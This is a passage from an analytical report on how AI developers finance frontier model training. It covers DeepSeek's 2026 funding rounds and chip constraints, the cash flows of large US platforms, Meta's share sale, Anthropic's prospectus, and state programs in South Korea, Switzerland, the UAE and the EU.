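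The export controls also delayed DeepSeek. The 36Kr report attributes V4's delay to the move to Huawei's chips and to changes in how the company made decisions. ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek, as a national champion, carried more of the burden of proving Chinese chips than its competitors, some of which relied on smuggled chips or rented Nvidia machines abroad. When V4 came out, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing limited how many V4-Pro customers it could serve, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei shipped more of its new machines.

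DeepSeek's position improved during the year, and by December it was serving V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. But the improvement was in running models for users, where Huawei's chips are already competitive, and is little evidence about training.

### The first outside money

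DeepSeek opened talks with outside investors in mid-April 2026, according to 36Kr. That month they discussed an investment of at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation (The Decoder, *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, 2026). At the low end of the estimates, that would have paid for about a year of work on a model the size of K3. Two months later, DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation of over $50 billion.

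Liang made the largest contribution, about 20 billion yuan (around $3 billion). Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, invested about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. The state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund had considered leading the round but invested only about $150 million.

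The terms gave investors almost no control. Most of them put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, not directly into DeepSeek. They have no votes and cannot sell their stakes for five years. Only the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Liang is therefore nearly as free to choose his research as he was when he used his own money.

Accounts of why DeepSeek raised money differ but are compatible. Insiders quoted by 36Kr said it needed funds to train larger models and to recruit and keep researchers. DeepSeek had lost staff to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and others. A funding round helps with hiring even before the company spends the money, because it puts a value on employees' shares.

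The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the decision. The timing fits, because Anthropic released a preview of Mythos in April, the month the talks began. But DeepSeek's training failure came in 2025, well before Mythos. Mythos may have led Liang to act on problems he already had, and it could also help explain why the target grew so quickly.

In a third account, industry insiders told 36Kr that Liang had discussed an exclusive investment with the head of a large company that wanted a 20 percent stake, and that Liang had refused. Many investors without votes would have suited him better than one large shareholder with a say in the company.

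The Wall Street Journal's sources said that DeepSeek would spend the new money on research and on expanding its computing infrastructure. These accounts describe a company that could continue as it was without outside money but wanted to do more than its owner's money allowed.

### The leaked remarks

In July 2026 a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors circulated on the Chinese internet. Bloomberg could not verify it (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). DeepSeek paused its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by reports about his comments. His reaction suggests that the meeting took place, but the transcript may still be inaccurate in places. The translations are also unofficial. The Low Down (2026), a Momentum Works newsletter, published only part of the transcript and warned that its version might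 contain errors.

Liang's remarks about chips are consistent with a limit that more money would not remove. He reportedly told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 chips, while training a frontier model would take about 200,000. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies the 16,000 as Ascend 950s and adds that larger internet companies received more. Liang reportedly said those companies needed the chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he was buying from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese chip industry.

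Cunningham's estimates imply that the 16,000 chips, if they did nothing else, would need about five months for a run the size of K3 and two months for one the size of V4-Pro. But he also estimates that serving DeepSeek's customers and doing much of its post-training could keep them busy. If Liang meant Huawei chips, 200,000 of them could complete a run seven times the size of K3 in 90 days. So 200,000 chips is about right for a developer that wants to match the leaders, and far more than one needs to stay several months behind them.

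Liang's reported remarks about money seem to contradict each other. Asked about annotation, he reportedly said that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality work as it needed with the capital it had. He said that such work costs as much in China as in the United States, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data themselves. Later in the same meeting, he reportedly said that the main obstacle to better annotation was time, and that existing capital was enough to expand as fast as possible, with a ceiling "that isn't set by money or cards".

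These answers can both be true, since money may have limited how much annotation DeepSeek could buy before the round, while the time it takes to find and train skilled annotators limits how fast annotation can grow now. The second answer was a reply to a question about spending after the fundraising, so "existing capital" may include the new billions. That makes the answer weak evidence that DeepSeek could have managed without them.

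Liang also reportedly expected a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026 and thought DeepSeek might be close to a profit in 2027. That revenue could pay for much of a K3-sized program, but not for matching the leaders. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent." ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally and reads it as reassurance that he would manage their money carefully.

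### The second round

The pause did not last. DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan in July. By October it had increased its target to 50 billion and then 80 billion, and it finally raised about 100 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek raises $15 billion*. World Journal gave the exact sum as 105.5 billion yuan. The 31 new members of the investors' partnership include Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom. Most outside investors again received no votes. They accepted almost non-negotiable terms because more of them wanted to invest than DeepSeek would let in.

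| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 51B yuan ($7.5B) | 105.5B yuan ($15.7B) |
| Liang's contribution | about 20B yuan | apparently little or nothing |
| Liang's stake afterward | 81.65% | 67.4% |

Liang's falling stake suggests that he bought few or no shares in the second round. DeepSeek's registered capital grew by 21.1 percent, so if he had bought none, his stake would have fallen from 81.65 percent to 67.4 percent (81.65 ÷ 1.211), the figure in the company registry. If he bought few or none, he supplied about 40 percent of the June money but only about 13 percent of the money from both rounds.

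He may not have had much more cash to give. The Straits Times put his fortune at $55 billion in November, but Bloomberg estimated DeepSeek's value at $86 billion, and his two-thirds stake would account for almost all of that fortune. To buy chips with that wealth, he would have to sell shares or borrow against them, and both depend on the markets.

DeepSeek is spending part of the money on chips. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). That is ten times the allocation that Liang reportedly mentioned to investors and four-fifths of what he said frontier training required. It is also about a fifth of the 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips that Huawei planned to ship in 2026, according to ChinaTalk. For training, 160,000 of Huawei's chips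 match only about 16,000 to 20,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, by Cunningham's estimate. DeepSeek can evidently use its money to get around part of the export controls, but it needs many more chips to do the same work, and it can buy only as many as Huawei can supply.

### How long the money would last

Liang's $3 billion would pay for four to ten years of K3-sized development, at an estimated $300 million to $700 million a year. But a follower that starts four months behind and keeps its budget flat falls a year behind in 15 months to just under three years. With a flat budget, DeepSeek would have dropped out of the near-frontier group between the summer of 2027 and early 2029, counting from V4's release.

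To keep its lag behind the leaders constant, DeepSeek would have to increase its spending as fast as they do, currently by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If its total spending grew at that rate, the money would last as follows.

| First year's bill | Liang's $3B | First round, $7.4B | Both rounds, about $23B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300M | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 4.1 years |
| $700M | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |

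The calculation leaves out revenue and assumes that staff and data costs grow as fast as computing costs, which they may not. Even so, it explains why a follower with billions might go to investors. Liang could have kept DeepSeek near the frontier for about two more years on his own. The first round's outside money added seven to nine months, and the second round, though twice as large, added only about eleven more months. When costs grow this fast, even a very large sum lasts only a short time unless the developer also finds customers who pay for the next model.

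### Plans for a listing

DeepSeek's next source of money would be a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. It has hired the brokerage CITIC Securities to prepare the listing, according to a Reuters report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected the listing in early 2027.

AI shares fell sharply after Anthropic's IPO in November 2026. Z.ai's shares had fallen more than 85 percent from their June peak, and MiniMax's had dropped below their issue price, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). The Financial Times reported that China's securities regulator had informally told banks to pause new listings.

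DeepSeek had finished its second round by then, so a delay would not immediately leave it short of cash. If Liang had waited until the winter to look for investors, he would probably have had to accept a lower price or give them voting rights.

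## Companies that pay from profits or revenue

Liang Wenfeng paid for DeepSeek out of a hedge fund's earnings. Other developers have much larger sources of cash, such as search advertising, online shopping or customers who pay to use AI models. Whether that cash is enough depends on whether the developer wants to follow the frontier or lead it. Following at the scale of Kimi K3 costs an estimated $300 million to $700 million a year. Leading costs tens of billions of dollars for research alone, and the leaders also need data centers to serve their customers.

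### What counts as the AI bill

A company's operating cash flow is the cash its business brings in after it has paid suppliers, staff and taxes. If capital expenditure is higher than that, free cash flow is negative and the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

Capital expenditure is a poor measure of what a company spends on its own models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy many of their chips to rent to cloud customers, and Meta uses its chips to select advertisements as well as to train models. A laboratory that rents its chips records the rent as an operating cost. Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, as Tully reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), although the company spent $8.95 billion on computing. Some of the capital expenditure on the chips Anthropic uses appears in the accounts of Google and Amazon, which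 rent chips to it.

The table gives the cash flows in billions of dollars. The figures for single platforms cover July to September 2026.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Free cash flow a year earlier | Raised from investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 24.5 | 28.7 in debt, 12.4 in shares |
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | about 1 | 48.1 in long-term debt |
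| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 10.6 | 37.5 in stock, priced in October |
| Microsoft | – | 45.2 | 18.6 | – | bought back 4.4 in shares |
| These four and Oracle, January–September | 542.9 | 556.9 | −14.0 | 143.5 | – |
| Anthropic, January–June | 3.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 | – | 65 in a private round |

### Cash flow at the large American platforms

The combined figures in the table come from a Reuters analysis, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' operating cash flow rose 29 percent to a record. Their capital expenditure doubled and exceeded operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011.

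The companies first freed up cash by returning less money to shareholders. They cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion a year later. Alphabet and Meta, which had spent $66.5 billion on buybacks in that period of 2025, bought none in 2026. Dividends, which investors treat as a commitment, rose slightly to $37 billion. When buybacks had almost disappeared, Alphabet and Amazon borrowed money, and Alphabet also sold new shares.

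Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly temporary. During the quarter, it paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*) and built up stocks of its own AI chips, which it now sells to other companies. Its inventory rose by $3.2 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Without the fine and the inventory increase, the shortfall would have been only about $0.7 billion. But Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from investors, more than four times the shortfall, and still had to spend $63 billion to $73 billion on capital expenditure in the last quarter to meet its plan for the year.

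Amazon had the widest gap, with capital expenditure almost 80 percent higher than its operating cash flow. Its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, compared with $14.8 billion in the previous twelve months. Microsoft remained in surplus, partly because outside suppliers delivered data-center capacity late. It had planned to invest about $50 billion in the quarter and invested $45.2 billion, including equipment on finance leases. If the suppliers had delivered on time and Microsoft had paid in cash, its free cash flow would have been about $14 billion.

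The four platforms also raised their combined guidance for 2026 from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion by October, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. 王 reported that the credit-rating agency S&P Global expects the four platforms, together with Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow as a group in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

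### Meta's share sale

Meta is the clearest case of a very profitable company that turned to shareholders for AI money. Its capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025. In its results of October 21, 2026, Meta (2026) forecast $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026 and reported negative free cash flow of $2.12 billion for the quarter. That was its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2012, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

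Meta's shares fell 7 percent the next day. The company had told investors that its AI plans would require "hundreds of billions of dollars" in new funding in the coming years, according to Financial Express' *Meta's $95 billion AI bet*. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) traces the phrase to a proxy filing, a document for shareholders voting on company matters, and describes the funding as a potential need. On October 26 Meta announced that it would raise $95 billion, and it increased the sum to $97.5 billion when it set the price.

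| Part of the plan | Amount | When Meta receives the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred stock that converts into ordinary shares | $12.5B | at closing, planned for October 29, 2026 |
| Ordinary Class A shares, through forward sales | $25B | by November 19, 2027 |
| New Class C shares without votes, sold gradually at market prices | up to $60B | not before 2027 |

Meta's preferred stock pays holders 6.5 percent a year on each $1,000 of stock until August 2029, in cash or, within limits, in shares (Meta, 2026). Each $1,000 of stock then converts into 1.6 ordinary shares if the share price is $625 or less (1,000 ÷ 1.6), 1.362 shares if it is about $734 or more, and a number in between at prices between those. The dividends cost Meta about $810 million a year, more than the estimated cost of a year of near-frontier development.

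In a forward sale, banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors immediately, and the company delivers new shares and collects the money later. Meta can therefore fix the price of $25 billion of stock now and take the cash when it needs it, up to a settlement deadline. dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026) gives the deadline and estimates Meta's net proceeds at $24.9 billion.

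The first two parts sold well. Meta raised the Class A offering from $22.5 billion to $25 billion and priced it at $625 a share, less than 1 percent below that day's close. Some of the demand came from Meta's suppliers. Nvidia said it would invest $3 billion, and together with AMD and Broadcom it had expressed interest in up to $5 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Critics of such deals worry that chipmakers are helping to finance their own sales. Meta has not settled the timing or terms of the largest part, the $60 billion of Class C shares, so most of the plan still depends on the stock market in 2027.

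Meta wanted the money for later spending, because it had committed to about $825 billion of future payments, mostly for data centers and computing. It did not need the money to pay its bills in 2026. At the end of September it held $82.45 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover shortfalls like the third quarter's for more than nine years. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, will also keep voting control because the Class C shares have no votes, much the same arrangement that DeepSeek's investors accepted.

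Spending at this level has not guaranteed Meta a place among the leaders. Its models in 2025 "fell flat in Silicon Valley", according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). Meta said that Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at coding and at financial and legal questions, but outsiders had not yet tested the claim when Meta published its results.

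### How much the platforms could pay alone

Meta's operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was $97 billion, according to ANI's *Meta targets up to USD 95 billion in capital offerings* (2026), or about $355 million a day. A year of near-frontier development would cost Meta one to two days of that cash flow, and Alphabet at most a day and a half of its own. If the cost grew 3.5-fold each year, as frontier training costs do, a program that cost $700 million in the first year would cost about $30 billion in the fourth, which is still less than a quarter of Meta's current annual operating cash flow.

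The platforms could pay for a leader's research too, at least for now. Anthropic spent about $26 billion a year on research compute, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 and assuming research kept its two-thirds share of the company's computing. That is about 20 percent of Meta's annualized operating cash flow and 15 percent of Alphabet's. Staff and data would add to the bill, but both companies could pay it without borrowing if they spent less on other things.

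This may not last, because research costs are growing much faster than the platforms' cash flow. If spending on research compute also grows 3.5-fold a year, it would rise from $26 billion to about $90 billion after one year and $320 billion after two. Alphabet's operating cash flow grew 13 percent in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, it would rise from $170 billion a year to about $217 billion over the same two years. Alphabet could then pay to lead from its own cash only if AI products brought in far more money or the leaders slowed their spending.

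Data centers are the reason the platforms need outside money already. If Alphabet and Meta had limited their capital expenditure in 2026 to their operating cash flow, at the pace of the first nine months, they would have had to reduce their plans as follows:

- Alphabet from $195–205 billion to about $170 billion, a cut of 13 to 17 percent
- Meta from $135–145 billion to about $129 billion, a cut of 4 to 11 percent

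These cuts don't account for dividends, and both companies could have used savings to avoid some of the cuts. The five companies together could also have repeated their 2025 budgets without outside funding. If they had spent $277 billion on lasting assets again a year later, as they did in the first nine months of 2025, they would have had $266 billion left over. They need lenders and shareholders to fund the growth in their spending since then.

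Cutting back may be harder than these sums suggest, because the companies have signed contracts years ahead. Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). A company whose cash flow fell would still owe what it had committed. It could easily protect a follower-sized research budget, since that budget is tiny beside the contracts, but it could not quickly cut its total spending to a follower's level.

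SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, is less able than the four platforms to pay from profits or revenue. Finance.ua reported that SpaceX plans $88.1 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. The $86 billion it raised by going public in June would not quite cover the 2026 spending, so it has also arranged to lease about $40 billion of chips and servers from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo.

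### Chinese companies with other businesses

Several Chinese AI developers belong to companies that earn their money from other businesses. ByteDance earns it from advertising on its video apps, Alibaba from online shopping and cloud computing, Tencent from games and WeChat, Xiaomi from phones and other devices, and Meituan from food delivery and local services. These developers don't need outside investors or paying customers for their models as long as the parent company's managers keep funding them.

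Tencent's investment in DeepSeek gives an idea of how much such a company can spare. In June 2026, Tencent paid 10 billion yuan, about $1.5 billion, for a non-voting minority stake while also developing its own models. That sum would pay for two to five years of development at the scale of K3, if the yearly cost stayed the same.

Meituan has disclosed enough about LongCat 2.0 to estimate its cost. Running 50,000 chips for the final run's estimated 33 days would be roughly 40 million chip-hours. Nobody outside the company knows its hourly cost per chip, but at $1 to $2, the final run would have cost $40 million to $80 million. If final runs used between 9.6 percent of research compute, as at OpenAI, and 22.6 percent, as at MiniMax, computing for the whole program would have cost $180 million to $830 million.

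A delivery company may have spent as much as a near-frontier developer, but it did not get a near-frontier model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about as much computing to train and came closer to the frontier, so the difference must come from something else, such as better data, better methods or more experienced researchers. Companies with large cash flows can hire such researchers away from rivals, as several did from DeepSeek.

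These companies, like DeepSeek, are probably limited more by chips than by cash. But the largest of them have an advantage over independent laboratories, if Liang's reported remarks about Huawei's allocations are right.

### Anthropic's profit, cash and commitments

Anthropic has no older business to fund its AI work, so its October 2026 prospectus is the best evidence of whether revenue from customers can pay for staying at the frontier. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It made its first operating profit, almost $1 billion, in the second quarter.

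The profit lasted one quarter, as the cost of short-term computing pushed Anthropic back into a loss in the third. The company had also lost more in the first quarter than it made in the second, so it ended the half-year with an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss for the half-year was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares and of similar instruments. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

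Cash flow is a better measure of whether Anthropic could pay its own way. Its operating cash flow was $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, and its free cash flow, after small capital expenditure, was about $3.45 billion. These figures already account for research costs, so customers' payments covered Anthropic's research for those six months, with money left over. This is partly because Anthropic pays employees partly in shares, which lowers its profit but uses no cash.

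Anthropic also has large reserves, with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Hindustan Times, though Tully puts the sum at $122 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion since its founding and still has $131 billion. On that count, it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money. But it needed outside money before it had much revenue, and most of its cash arrived recently, including $65 billion from a single funding round in May 2026.

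Anthropic's commitments are several times larger than its reserves. Tully totals seven computing contracts in the prospectus at $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70 percent). Mowshowitz estimates total commitments at roughly $800 billion. By early November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

The reserves would cover that first year almost twice over, even without any revenue. Paying for later years depends on growth. If the $895 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is equivalent to $67 billion a year, which also has to cover staff and other costs. Some of the contracts run for up to 20 years, which would lower the yearly payments, but others end much sooner.

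Revenue growth has already slowed, from about 140 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that a company that buys computing in advance could go bankrupt if its growth came a year late or was fivefold instead of tenfold. Anthropic told investors it might need to raise money sooner than expected.

Much of the money available to Anthropic comes from its suppliers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may add up to $15 billion. Google has invested about $23 billion and has promised $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets. Anthropic can also borrow up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through convertible notes, and $15 billion from banks. Customers who buy Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first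 half of 2026. Anthropic therefore relies on the finances of Amazon and Google, whose free cash flow was negative in the third quarter.

The company planned to raise up to $100 billion by going public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. It listed in November 2026, and AI shares fell sharply afterward.

### Why a leading laboratory cannot simply become a follower

Anthropic could cover a follower's costs from its reserves for almost five years, even if those costs started at $700 million and grew 3.5-fold each year. But it might not keep its current income as a follower. Its customers pay for some of the best models available, and many could switch if it fell a year behind.

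Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, though it still rose by 45 percent. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models losing ground to those of OpenAI and others, although some people blame the summer season. If he is right, even a few months of weaker models can greatly slow a laboratory's growth. One quarter is little evidence, but falling behind is a much greater risk for an independent laboratory than for Meta or Tencent, which would still earn money from advertising or games.

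Large platforms face a weaker version of the same pressure. According to Finance.ua, Google's management has acknowledged that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links. A platform may therefore have to keep up with the leaders to protect its existing business, even when the new one earns less.

### Laboratories that depend on investors

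The smaller independent laboratories are far from paying their own way. Epoch AI's breakdown of their accounts for 2025 makes it possible to compare revenue with total expenses:

| | Revenue | Expenses | Share that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, nine months | $53M | $314M | 17% |
| Z.ai, six months | $27M | $312M | 9% |

At those rates, investors had to supply about $350 million a year to MiniMax and $570 million to Z.ai, minus any staff pay given in shares. Both companies have since sold shares to the public. Their income may have risen in 2026, but following the frontier also became more expensive.

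Moonshot relies on private investors. The $2 billion it raised in May 2026 would last three to seven years at the estimated cost of a K3-sized program, if that cost stayed flat. If Moonshot kept pace with the leaders and its cost grew 3.5-fold each year, the money would last 18 to 26 months, not counting revenue. Mistral, the French developer, also depends on investors.

Z.ai can raise money by selling shares, but the terms can change quickly. By the winter of 2026 its shares had fallen more than 85 percent from their June peak. To raise the same amount at that price, it would have to sell more than six times as many shares as in June. It could still raise the money, but its existing owners would give up a much larger part of the company for each year near the frontier.

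## States and wealthy individuals as funders

A government or a billionaire can in principle fund an AI laboratory without banks or outside shareholders, and both can afford the $300 million to $700 million a year it costs to stay near the frontier. But the state programs of South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates released models half a year or more behind the leaders, and Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, funded his AI company mostly with outside money.

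### South Korea's competition

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build Korean models that could rival the best American and Chinese ones. It announced 530 billion won, about $380 million, for the whole project, roughly what one developer near the frontier spends in a year. In January 2026 the ministry cut two teams and later admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies. In August it cut Motif and kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). It planned to choose two finalists at the end of the year.

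The ministry also supplies chips, about 768 of Nvidia's B200s in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, a little over twice that of the H800. At 25 percent utilization, 1,000 of them could perform this many operations in six months:

1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.25 × 3,600 × 4,380 hours ≈ 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 37 percent of the estimate for pre-training Kimi K3. If each team gets 1,000 chips, it must fit both its experiments and its final run into that compute. If the three teams share 1,000 chips, each gets about an eighth of the compute estimated for K3's pre-training. Renting 1,000 B200s for a year at $4 per chip-hour would cost $35 million, far less than a near-frontier program needs, though the companies can add their own chips.

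Teams have to build their models themselves. In January the ministry ruled out Naver Cloud's model because part of it used parameters from Alibaba's Qwen. In August the outside experts again checked every model against a minimum standard of independence, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026).

The ministry tracks the teams' progress on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, the best Korean model trailed the world's best by 19 points in January (32 against GPT-5.2's 51) and by 16 points in August (47 against Claude Opus 5's 63). The Korean model that scored 47 was Motif 3, from the team the ministry had just cut.

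The three remaining teams are further behind. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points in the August evaluation. Motif received 11.9, and all four teams, including Motif, averaged 9.48. If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, the remaining three averaged about 35 on the index. Each scored at least 31, so the best must have scored at most about 42. That leaves a gap of at least 21 points, wider than in January.

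Motif 3 was more than seven months behind OpenAI. When it came out in July 2026, it still scored below GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. This assumes that the index did not change in between.

The ministry cut Motif, its best-scoring team, because it was looking for more than benchmark scores. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had shown outstanding technical ability but did less well on usability and applicability. Motif's lead on the index was worth only 2.4 points over the average team, while the best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user tests. The government also wanted models for a public AI service that it planned to launch in December, according to *‘국가대표 AI’ 새달 2차 평가… 승부처는 에이전트 능력·운영 효율* (민, 2026). Upstage's Solar Open2 suits that service because it activates only 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters at a time and can run on two H200 chips.

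Both the ministry and the teams know this approach will not reach the frontier. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said small models alone could hardly close the gap with the big technology companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). SK Telecom enlarged its model from 519 billion to 688 billion parameters. Ryu cited Anthropic's Mythos 5, Kimi K3 and tightening export controls as reasons South Korea needed its own top-tier models, and said the government was discussing a new support scheme for them (OhmyNews, *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*).

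### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. They had about 20 million francs of public research money and more than 10 million chip-hours on Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer. They trained the model from scratch. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the usual rule for pre-training gives:

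6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The Apertus run took about 6 million chip-hours, which implies a utilization of about 30 percent, a normal level for pre-training. It used about twice as much computing as DeepSeek's V3, a much stronger model released eight months earlier. Apertus scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was more than a year old and had trailed the best closed models when it came out, so Apertus was probably around two years behind the frontier.

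The size of the final run therefore does not explain the lag. DeepSeek had spent far more on experiments before its run, and it used a mixture-of-experts design, which gets more out of each operation. The Swiss team also chose to leave out text from websites that do not want AI companies to use it, cover more than 1,000 languages, and publish its data recipe and code along with the model. Each of these choices probably reduced performance to some degree in English, mathematics and programming, which the common benchmarks mostly test.

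### The United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, came closest to the frontier with Falcon 180B in September 2023. It trained the model from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used over a year later. Hugging Face placed Falcon 180B between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was then almost six months old, so Falcon 180B was further behind the frontier than that. The institute's later Falcon models were much smaller.

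A state university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 used a cheaper method in September 2025. They built K2 Think by taking Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and training it further to reason about mathematics and science. This saved the cost of pre-training, but the base model was already a year old. For the next version, released in January 2026, the university used a 70-billion-parameter model that it had trained itself.

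The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money, and its shortage of chips has eased. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Cunningham estimates that a K3-sized run takes 6 million chip-hours, which that many chips could in theory complete in about a week. But Abu Dhabi has put much of its AI money into other companies' laboratories. Its investment company MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Such stakes give the country a share of the profits, and perhaps better access to the models, without the risk that its own laboratory falls behind.

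### The European Union's gigafactories

The European Union plans to pay for computing rather than for a model. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centers where companies, universities and public bodies could train and run models. Up to €10 billion of EU and national money would back them, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

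Much less of this money is certain. The EU's own contribution comes in two phases:

| | Up to four smaller sites | Up to three larger sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | €100M each | €200M each | €1B |
| Second phase | €400M each | €800M each | €4B |

Member states would match these sums, bringing the total to €10 billion. The first phase comes to €1 billion, about the amount that *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) describes as committed.

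A finished EU AI gigafactory would have enough chips for a follower. Each of the smaller sites must start with at least as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now and later triple that number, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. That factory, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips. A developer could complete a K3-sized training run on 24,000 GB300s in about ten days. The chips would be American, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them.

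The sites will come late, however. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027 and sign contracts that year. The sites must start operating within 18 months of signing, so some could open as late as the first half of 2029. If the cost of staying near the frontier grows 3.5-fold a year, a program that costs $300 million to $700 million now will cost $3.7 billion to $8.6 billion in two years. The plan also does not name a developer to train a European model, and it does not pay for the developer's researchers.

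### Money, chips, people or purpose

| Program | Public money | Chips | How the model was made | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 530B won (about $380M) | about 768 B200s, then about 1,000 | from scratch, as a condition | over 7 months for Motif 3, longer for the remaining teams |
| Switzerland | about 20M francs, plus chip time | about 6M chip-hours | from scratch | probably about 2 years |
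| United Arab Emirates | no published total | up to 4,096 A100s for Falcon 180B | Falcon from scratch, the first K2 Think on Qwen | about 6 months or more for Falcon 180B |
| European Union | about €1B committed, up to €10B planned | none yet | no model | – |

A shortage of money and chips best explains the lag behind the frontier in South Korea. Its whole AI budget would pay for about one near-frontier program for a year, and several teams had to share it. Shortages explain much less of the lag in Switzerland, which used more computing power than DeepSeek but got a weaker model, and in the United Arab Emirates, which could afford a large program but has chosen not to run one.

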